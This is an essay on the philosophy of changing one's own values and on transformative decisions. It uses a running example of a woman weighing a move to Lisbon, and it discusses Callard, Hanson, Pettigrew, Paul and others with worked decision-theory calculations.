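Ines could begin as a self-cultivator and become an aspirant later. One Thursday she might read a paragraph aloud, like the sound of it without knowing why, and suspect that she is missing something. If she goes back to the paragraph the next day and asks the man at the next desk what he hears in it, her wish for easier Tuesdays doesn't explain why. She could keep that wish and still be an aspirant, since Callard excludes only people who have no other reason. Her practical reasons could get her to open the novel, but she couldn't decide to suspect that she was missing something,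 because that depended on what she noticed as she read.

### Did she like it all along?

Hanson isn't convinced that aspirants acquire new values. He imagines a man who thinks he dislikes mushrooms. The man enjoys a lasagna and is then told it had a few mushrooms in it. Later he enjoys a sauce and is told it was a mushroom sauce. Finally he eats a plate of mushrooms and admits he likes them. Hanson thinks the man would have liked them twelve years earlier if he had tried them, so he has learned something about his values rather than changed them.

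Decision theory can describe Ines in the same way. Let the possible states of the world include facts about her own tastes. Suppose an evening with a Portuguese novel would be worth 12 to her if she is the sort of person who loves the language and 8 if she isn't, and that she thinks the two equally likely. Its expected utility is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 12 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 8 = 10.$$

If she then finds that she loves Portuguese, the figure rises to 12. As with the man in the supermarket, only her probabilities have changed.

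Callard agrees that some cases are like this. If Hanson already knew that he liked quiet streets and well-spaced lights, and found them in Paris, he wouldn't have acquired a new value there. He would have acquired one if he had always hated walking at night and Paris had taught him to love it. She grants that he must always have had the potential to love it, but this is trivially true of anything anyone does.

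Callard's main reply is a comparison with mathematics. A student learns that a square drawn on the diagonal of another has twice its area. It is more natural to say that he has learned some geometry than that he has discovered he was always the sort of person who would think so. Plato held that such knowledge is already in the soul and that learning is recollection. Callard wouldn't much mind a similar theory of values, as long as it allowed for enough hidden ones. Perhaps everyone has the same values waiting to be recollected. She would still distinguish looking inward to find out what one values, as in therapy, from going to Paris and coming to love it.

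Hanson doubts that his dispute with Callard matters much, because people would live in about the same way whoever was right. But it could matter to Ines if she still finds the novel dull at Christmas. Hanson's view suggests that she probably isn't a lover of Portuguese and should think about stopping, while Callard's suggests that she may not yet have learned to appreciate what is good in the novel. Callard says that a person listening to classical music can try to like it by attending to what is good about it, rather than only waiting to see whether she likes it.

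Callard's account also has a danger that Hanson's mostly avoids, because early disappointment can always seem a reason to try harder. Callard acknowledges that people can become so determined to see the value in a subject, or in a lover, that they put in more and more effort and get nowhere. Ines would do well to decide in advance how long she will try, and to ask the man at the next desk how long it took him.

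### What counts as changing one's own values

In 2026, Callard and Hanson returned to the subject in Minds Almost Meeting's *Can We Change Values?* By then Hanson accepted that values change, although standard decision theory assumes that they don't, and he wanted to know how to manage the change. He thinks people should be ready to reconsider their values, since they pick them up hastily from parents, films and whatever else is around. He would like a collection of tools for this, such as thinking harder about where one's values lead, checking whether one's choices in similar cases fit together, and spending time with people whose values one would like to absorb.

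Callard objects that doubt is a tool for examining beliefs, which people can test by asking whether they are true. She suggests that valuing something involves tending to believe it is valuable, to want to engage with it, and to have feelings such as loss or anger about it. She thinks square dancing is valuable, for example, but has no interest in doing it. This helps explain why an argument could raise Ines's opinion of Portuguese without making her love it.

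Callard says people improve their values by coming to appreciate more fully something they already appreciate a little, and that other values then recede. As a student she collected books, until she realized that she cared about the ideas in them. She can't explain how she lost interest in books without explaining how she discovered ideas. Hanson says he came to care less about the usual marks of status. Callard thinks this was because he came to care more about insight. Hanson agrees that he did, but says he also met people with high status and was unimpressed by what they got out of it.

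Callard and Hanson disagree most about which changes in values are a person's own doing. Callard thinks that only the effort to appreciate something more fully is "agentic", meaning that the person exercises agency over the value itself. She thinks watching a film in order to be changed by it is more like taking a pill to acquire a belief. Someone making the effort she means with exercise starts from a dim sense that exercise is really good, not from the thought that enjoying it would make her healthier. Hanson replies that someone who knows what a process will do to her values and starts it for that reason is using it to change them. Callard answers that dying would also eliminate all of a person's values, and nobody would call that a way of changing one's mind.

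Hanson seems to be right about responsibility. A man who joins a gang knowing that it will make him callous can't later say that his callousness just happened to him. If Ines spends her Thursdays with the grandmother in the hope of catching her love of the language, and it works, she can take some credit. But Callard's distinction still matters, because someone who absorbs a value from the people around her may absorb a bad one just as easily. Ines is fond enough of the grandmother to laugh at all her proverbs, including the half that aren't funny. She has some chance of noticing the difference if she is also trying to work out what is good about them.

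## Which values should decide when a choice will change them

A firm in Lisbon has offered Ines's partner a job, and the couple will go only if she agrees. He has a dozen aunts and cousins there who eat together most nights. She thinks she would be better off staying, because if they moved she would lose nearly all her quiet evenings and live a flight away from her friends. But she expects living there to change her. After a few years she might love the crowded dinners and find an evening alone a little bleak, and then she would value her life in Lisbon more than she now values her life at home.

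Learning to love Portuguese looked worthwhile by the values she already had, but moving to Lisbon would seem worthwhile only after the move had changed her values. So she has to decide whether to judge the move by her present values, the ones she would come to have, or some mixture of the two.

Her expectation is realistic. Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021) mentions research by the social psychologist Anat Bardi suggesting that emigrants' values shift to fit the society they join.

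The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit thought that ordinary decision theory doesn't cover choices like this. In *Big Decisions* (2006), she compares the theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for subatomic particles or outer space. Her early summary in *Opting* contrasts conversion and drifting with big decisions that transform the person who makes them. Ines would be drifting if she went to Lisbon for a fortnight, kept changing her return flight, and noticed three years later that she lived there.

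### Judging by present values

The argument for using present values is the same as Gandhi's reason for refusing the pill. It is especially attractive when someone expects their values to get worse. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), retells Derek Parfit's example of a young Russian count, Pyotr, who will inherit large estates. Pyotr is a socialist and signs a document giving the land to the peasants who farm it. Only his wife, Anna, can cancel the document. He has seen other young socialists lose their ideals, so he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to cancel it. Years later, he has lost his own ideals and asks her to. Parfit thinks Anna should refuse, and it is hard to disagree.

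But we may side with the young Pyotr mainly because we approve of him. Suppose he had been a greedy young man who made Anna promise never to let him give the land away. If he grew kinder with age, few people would want her to keep that promise.

The rule also seems too strict about parenthood. Pettigrew spent more than a decade trying to decide whether to adopt a child. He knew that adopting would leave him less time for his friends, which was a drawback by his values at the time. But he had also watched some of his friends become parents and come to value time with their children more than time with him. If only present values count, even a slight preference for staying childless rules out adopting, however much he would have come to love being a parent.

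### Judging by later values

Some choices should obviously follow later tastes. In an earlier draft of the book, Pettigrew (2017) imagines someone offering on Monday to bring him ice cream on Friday. He likes lemon sorbet best on Mondays and dark chocolate best on Fridays, so he should ask for chocolate. His brother once jokingly relied on his current taste instead, saying he didn't want to learn to like broccoli because then he would end up eating it, and he hated it.

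Someone who thinks present values should decide can agree about the ice cream and the broccoli. On Monday, Pettigrew already values enjoying his food on Friday, and only which food he will enjoy changes. The rule that later values should decide goes further, because it applies even when what a person cares about changes. It has some appeal in Ines's case, because she might spend thirty years in Lisbon and would have her later values when she sat through the dinners.

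The rule makes it too easy to give up one's values. A woman in a misogynist society could do very well by the rule's standard if she came to value misogyny, perhaps better than if she had helped to change the society. Pettigrew finds this intolerable. Even when nobody is oppressed, we tend to say that people who swap their values for more convenient ones have sold out.

The rule can also undervalue a long project if it judges each moment only by what the person wants at that moment. Pettigrew describes a writer, Chinara, who would badly want to have finished a novel the whole time she was writing it, but would lose interest in having written it once it was finished. She would never have what she wanted at the time she wanted it, but it might still be reasonable for her to write the novel.

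People often apply the rule loosely, by asking whether they will be glad afterwards. Ines might say that if they go to Lisbon, she'll be glad they went. She probably will, but if they stay, her values won't change and she'll be glad they stayed. Pettigrew argues that Ines should instead compare how much she would value her life in Lisbon, if she went, with how much she would value her life at home, if she stayed.

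He illustrates the difference with two pills. The first makes a person love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and it comes with the sorbet. The second makes her hate both, though chocolate slightly less, and it comes with the chocolate. She'll wish she had chocolate if she takes the first, and be glad she doesn't have sorbet if she takes the second. But she should obviously take the first, because it gives her a dessert she loves.

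Even with the right comparison, later values can't be all that matters. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Deborah, wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, there will be no such risk. She would love either child so much that, by her later values, the two choices are equally good. Judging only by those values, she has no reason to wait. Pettigrew thinks she should wait because her present values strongly favor it, and they break the tie. (One could also say that she should think about the child, whatever she values.)

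### The person as a group

Pettigrew's own answer is to weigh both current and future values. He treats a person as something like a company made up of her past, present and future selves. The present self is the chief executive, who decides for all of them and later hands the job to a future self. The present self has to take the others into account because its decisions affect them, though it may be allowed to give its own values more weight.

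She does this with a weighted average. If U_i(a) is how much self i would value the life that option a leads to, then the option is worth

$$U(a) = \sum_i w_i\,U_i(a),$$

where none of the weights is negative and they add up to 1. When she isn't sure what an option will lead to, she uses her present beliefs about how likely each outcome is, and averages only the values.

Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who has to choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. She now values conformity slightly more than self-direction. Conservation work would suit her, and she would find police work frustrating. But police training tends to make people value conformity more, and if it changed her in this way, she would value police work more than she would ever value conservation work.

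Suppose conservation work is worth 6 to Aneri at every time, because it wouldn't change her values. Police work is worth 2 by her past and present values and 18 by the values she would acquire. If her future self has a share f of the total weight, police work is worth 2(1 − f) + 18f overall. That is more than 6 when f is more than a quarter, in which case she should join the police.

Ines can do the same sum. Staying is worth 6 to her, now and later. Moving is worth 3 by her present values and 10 by the new ones. If her present values have weight w, and she gives her past selves no weight, she should move if

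$$3w + 10(1-w) > 6,$$

which is true when w is less than 4/7. Since 4/7 is more than half, she should stay only if her present self counts for more than all her later selves together. The other two rules are the extreme cases. If only present values count, w is 1, moving is worth 3 and she stays. If only later ones count, w is 0, moving is worth 10 and she goes.

Pettigrew chooses averages because he thinks a compromise shouldn't be further from anyone's view than it has to be. If one self values moving at 3 and another at 10, a compromise of 12 is further from both than 10 is. He shows that for any compromise that isn't a weighted average, there is an alternative that is closer to every self's values by his measure of distance.

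People can agree on what to do for opposite reasons, which is a problem for the seemingly simpler method of letting the selves vote. Pettigrew gives the example of two friends deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*, which may be about the president or about modern politics in the city. Maura would give a film about the president 3 and one about city politics −5, and Noni would do the reverse. Each is 75 percent sure that the film is the kind she likes, so each expects 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1 from going, compared with 0 from staying at home, and would vote to go. Yet whichever film it is, one of them will get 3 and the other −5, for an average of −1.

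The same example is a problem for averaging because the answer can depend on how finely Maura and Noni describe the outcomes. If they rate "seeing *Washington*" as a single outcome, they both give it 1 and should go, but if they rate the two possible films separately, they should stay at home. Pettigrew's solution is to describe outcomes in enough detail that adding more wouldn't change how much anyone valued them, so Ines would need a much more detailed description than "living in Lisbon".

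### What sets the weights

Pettigrew thinks rationality places few constraints on what the weights should be. He suggests giving more weight to selves more closely connected to the present self, and describes three kinds of connection.

One reason to give weight to past values is that people made sacrifices for them. Suppose Roshni is deciding whether to go to university. Her late grandmother, who gave up much of her own free time to teach her, wanted her to go. It seems reasonable for this to tip the balance, and Pettigrew thinks people can treat their own past selves in the same way. Suppose that in her twenties Ines worked weekends for six years to buy a flat near the sea. She doesn't care much about the sea any more, but she could reasonably give some weight to what her younger self wanted, because she worked so long for it.

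Shared memories, beliefs and experiences also connect a person's present and future selves. Ines at seventy would share fewer of these with her present self than Ines at forty would, so her values at seventy might get less weight.

The last connection is having similar values. If we ignored it and weighted all selves equally, adapting to an oppressive society could again come out better than campaigning against it. Suppose a woman has one past, one present and one future self. Life under oppression is worth 2 to her past and present selves, and life after a successful campaign would be worth 3 to all three. If she could come to value life under oppression at more than 5, adapting would be the better choice under equal weights, because (2 + 2 + 5)/3 = 3. She could avoid this result by giving little weight to a future self whose values are so far from her own.

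Fernando's case shows how this works when someone can't control how his values will change. He is saving for retirement and can sign an irrevocable agreement to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities. He wants to sign, but he expects that when he retires he will want his children to have the money. Pettigrew thinks he should sign. The more strongly the older Fernando wants the money for his children, the further his values are from the younger Fernando's, and the less weight they get. If their weight depended only on how far off retirement was, a strong enough wish by the older Fernando would always outweigh the younger Fernando's.

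If the later Ines would value Lisbon at k instead of 10, moving is better when (1 − w)(k − 3) is more than 3, where 1 − w is the weight given to her later selves. That weight must be more than 3/7 when k is 10, but only more than 3/14 when k is 17. So if stronger feelings are never to win just by being stronger, the later selves' weight has to fall by at least half each time the gap between old and new values doubles. Pettigrew doesn't say that it has to fall this fast.

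If future selves count because our decisions affect them, it is also odd to count them less for disagreeing with us. We don't usually think we owe other people less consideration because their values differ from ours. This objection seems stronger in Ines's case than in Pyotr's, since there is nothing wrong with coming to love crowded dinners.

A later wish also doesn't always represent a new value. Pettigrew describes Bill, a lifelong atheist who has always been proud that he would face death without religion. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. Pettigrew thinks Bill's values haven't changed and that he is only tempted to act against them. Brenda, another atheist, finds God while looking at a Michelangelo sculpture and is fatally injured in a car accident on her way home. When she asks for a priest before she dies, we are more inclined to think she is acting on her real values.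 If Ines expects to cry for home during her first January in Lisbon, her case is closer to Bill's, and she shouldn't weigh that homesickness as if it were the values of a separate future self.

### Comparing the two scales

The Lisbon sum assumes that the 3 and the 10 are on the same scale. They may not be, because the unit and zero of a utility function are arbitrary. Pettigrew compares ignoring this to calculating the Earth's average temperature from Celsius readings in the north and Fahrenheit readings in the south.

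If a unit on the later Ines's scale were half as big as a unit on her present scale, and both scales had the same zero, her 10 would be 5 on the present scale. Moving would then be worth less than 6 whatever weights she used, so she should stay even if only her later values counted. Of the three rules, only the one that uses present values alone doesn't require comparing the two scales.

If we gave everyone's worst outcome 0 and their best outcome 1, a man who kept thinking up more horrible tortures would get a new 0 each time. That would raise his numbers for other outcomes, such as eating lemon ice cream, but he surely wouldn't have come to value ice cream more.

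Another idea is to find things that a person values equally before and after the change. Ines may think that chocolate ice cream will mean as much to her in Lisbon as it does at home. But this only means that ice cream will add as much to her day. Each complete life she could lead either is or isn't in Lisbon, so moving there may change how much she values all of them, with or without ice cream. The ice cream can therefore show that her scales of value before and after the move have units of the same size, but not that they have the same zero point.

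Pettigrew suggests comparing changes instead. Suppose that, by Ines's values before she moves, the difference between keeping her job and losing it is 7. After moving, she might judge that the value she places on her life in Lisbon has risen by the same amount. She valued that life at 3 before, so she now values it at 10. A second judgement of this kind, about another possible life, would fix the rest of the scale. Pettigrew thinks it is reasonable to expect people to be able to make these judgements.

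It may be reasonable after the move, when she can remember how she used to feel, but she has to decide beforehand. Pettigrew rejects a rival method that relies on imagining oneself in another person's place. One of his reasons is that it is hard to imagine being a future self with very different values, but his own method seems to need some of the same imagination.

### Choosing a worldview

Economists have used a similar sum to explain what people do, rather than to advise them. In the model of Bernheim and colleagues, people choose worldviews, which shape how they judge their experiences. In each period a person picks the worldview she will have in the next one. She ranks her options by

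$$w\,U_{\text{present}}(a) + (1-w)\,U_{\text{new}}(a),$$

where a is what she would do under the new worldview. A trait called mindset flexibility determines the weights, and the more flexible she is, the smaller w is. For a single choice between staying and moving, this gives Ines the same threshold of 4/7. But an inflexible person who stays isn't making a mistake in this model. Her w is just a fact about her, whereas Pettigrew offers her reasons for choosing one.

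The model also covers repeated choices. Suppose there are two worldviews and two possible actions, and each worldview favors a different action and values it more than the other worldview does. Someone with a mixture of the two worldviews then moves straight to one of them and stays there. Which one depends on how much of each she had at the start.

If both actions are worth more under one worldview than under the other, she ends up with that worldview even if she is quite inflexible. She may get there in small steps, judging each step partly by the values she acquired in the one before. Something similar could happen to Ines. Suppose her w is 0.7. Moving to Lisbon comes to 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.1, so she stays. But spending half of each year there might be worth 5 by her present values and 9 by the values she would then have. That comes to 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 9 = 6.2, so she does it. Two years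 later, moving for good might be worth 9 by her new values. It now comes to 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 10 = 9.3, so she moves. She ends up with a life that she rejected at the start and that would still be worth only 3 by her original values.

She could prevent this by thinking ahead about where the first step would lead. Bernheim and colleagues also consider people who don't think ahead and wrongly expect to keep each new worldview for good. They find that these people don't cycle between worldviews, because each switch leads them to value their own lives more than they did before. If their options are limited, they eventually stop switching. But Ines couldn't conclude that she had done well just because she valued her life more, any more than someone who had come to value oppression could.

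### Can she know what Lisbon would be worth?

The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks people in Ines's position may not have the numbers they need. As Oxford University Press (2021) summarizes her view, there may be no satisfactory reasons for making such choices, at least under some common assumptions about rational choice.

Paul calls an experience personally transformative if it changes what someone values, and epistemically transformative if it teaches him something he couldn't have learned otherwise. Her standard example of the second kind is Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. However much Mary knows about the physics of color, she doesn't know what it is like to see red until she leaves. Paul argues that becoming a parent can be epistemically transformative too. If someone can't know what being a parent will be like, he can't know how much he would value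 it, so he can't work out whether to become one.

One reply is that this is just another uncertainty, like whether Ines would love Portuguese. Pettigrew imagines that 10 percent of parents value being a parent at 10, 60 percent at 3 and 30 percent at −12. For someone who knew only this, becoming a parent would have an expected value of −0.8.

Ines could ask people who have moved to Lisbon how it changed them. Suppose she concludes there is only an even chance that her values will change. If they don't, moving will be worth 3 to her at every time. The expected value of moving is then half of 3 plus half of 3w + 10(1 − w), which is more than 6 only if w is less than 1/7. Her doubt about whether Lisbon would change her therefore makes the case for moving much weaker.

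Paul answers that anyone who decided like this would be alienated from her own choice. When Ines chooses between chocolate and strawberry ice cream, she can remember both and imagine eating each. But if she chose Lisbon because of what happened to other emigrants, she would be running her life by statistics. Paul compares this to giving up one's own point of view.

Pettigrew replies that this misdescribes how Ines would use the statistics. She would treat other people's experience as evidence of what she herself would come to value, whereas a person who adopts the majority's moral opinions because he lacks the courage to form his own learns nothing about what he himself thinks. This seems right, though the evidence may be poor. People who hated Lisbon may have left, so the emigrants she meets there may be mostly those who liked it.

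Paul's objection also depends on what decision theory is for. Suppose a man takes an umbrella because he always tries to dress like Mary Poppins, and taking it happens to be the best choice by his own beliefs and values. He is rational if decision theory is a standard only for what people choose, but not if it is also a standard for how they reach their decisions. Paul's argument applies mainly to the second kind of theory, since Ines could make the best choice by luck without knowing what Lisbon would be worth to her.

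It would be worse if there were no preferences to know yet. In *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents* (2019), McCoy and Ullman ask whether people facing these decisions have any preferences to decide with. If Ines has no settled view of how much her quiet evenings matter compared with her partner's family, even the 3 is made up.

### Working out what she already values

She may be able to settle some of this without changing her values. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) study agents who are uncertain about their own values and can work them out in more detail before choosing. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, such an agent can expect to do better by its own standards if it does so. They distinguish this from transformative change because the agent only becomes clearer about commitments it already has.

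In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and both want it. At first they assume that one's gain must be the other's loss. Then they think about why they want it. The arborist mainly wants the seeds, to grow more trees, and the baker wants the rind for pastries. "Sharing the orange" can mean several arrangements, and one of them gives both what they want.

"Moving to Lisbon" may be just as vague. Suppose Ines's 3 is the average of two lives she hasn't yet told apart. In one, the couple live above his aunt's restaurant, which is worth −1 to her. In the other, they live across the river and go to dinner on Sundays, which is worth 7. If she can choose between them, moving across the river is better than staying, judged by her present values, and she doesn't need to decide how much weight her later self should have. Like the arborist and the baker, she and her partner might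 find that they want different things from the move. He may care about the job and not mind where they eat.

The gain isn't guaranteed. If the two lives had been worth 2 and 4, telling them apart wouldn't have changed her decision, and she would have wasted the time she spent thinking. People also can't always work out how to trade one value against another by thinking longer. London and Mohseni discuss the philosopher Isaac Levi, who held that people sometimes have to choose before they have reconciled their values, because they don't have time or because there is no single right way to do it. He advised them to consider every possible weighting of their values, keep only the options that are best under at least one weighting, and use some further value to choose among those.

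Levi was concerned with values that a person holds at one time, but Ines could treat her present and later values in the same way. Staying is best if w is above 4/7 and moving is best if it is below, so she can't rule out either yet. If her partner also had an offer in Oslo, and living there was worth 4 by her present values and 5 by her later ones, she could reject it without choosing a weight. To decide between staying and moving, she might ask which would be easier to undo. They could rent out the flat for a year and then come back to it, though by then she might no longer want to.

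### When the rules agree

Suppose a person values staying as she is at s, and a change would be worth p by her present values and q by her new ones. If p and q are both greater than s, she should make the change under all three rules, provided the two scales are comparable. Ines's plan to love Portuguese meets this condition. By her present values, the change would raise the worth of a Thursday from 4 to 8. If she also came to value the language more, so that an evening of study was worth 14 to her instead of 10, the same Thursday would be worth 12 by her new values. She doesn't need to know how much weight to give her later self, because the change is better by both her present and her new values.

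However, all three rules depend only on what the chooser values. A woman who already accepts an unjust arrangement might prefer, both now and later, to accept it more cheerfully. That change would satisfy the rules, but someone who thought her present values were mistaken would not approve of it.

When one of p and q is above s and the other is below it, the rules disagree, and the answer depends on whether w is above or below

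$$\frac{q-s}{q-p}.$$

In the Lisbon case only the later self approves, but the opposite can also happen. Pettigrew's Cheragh has been planning a great novel for five years. It would meet her present literary standards, but writing it would raise them, and she would then consider the book a failure. Suppose not writing it is worth 5 to her, and writing it is worth 8 by her present standards and 3 by her later ones. She should write it if w is more than 2/5. She can't decide by trying to avoid regret, because she would regret either choice. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay as they are and she'll wish she had.

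Giving some weight to both selves seems better than ignoring either, because it can explain why Deborah should wait and why a slight preference for childlessness shouldn't always win. But Ines can't use this approach to decide whether to go to Lisbon until she has chosen a weight, and Pettigrew thinks that reasonable people can choose different ones. She could try to make the decision less sensitive to the weight by looking for a flat across the river or finding out whether Lisbon is likely to change her. If her answer still depends on whether w is a half or two-thirds, neither going nor staying would be irrational.
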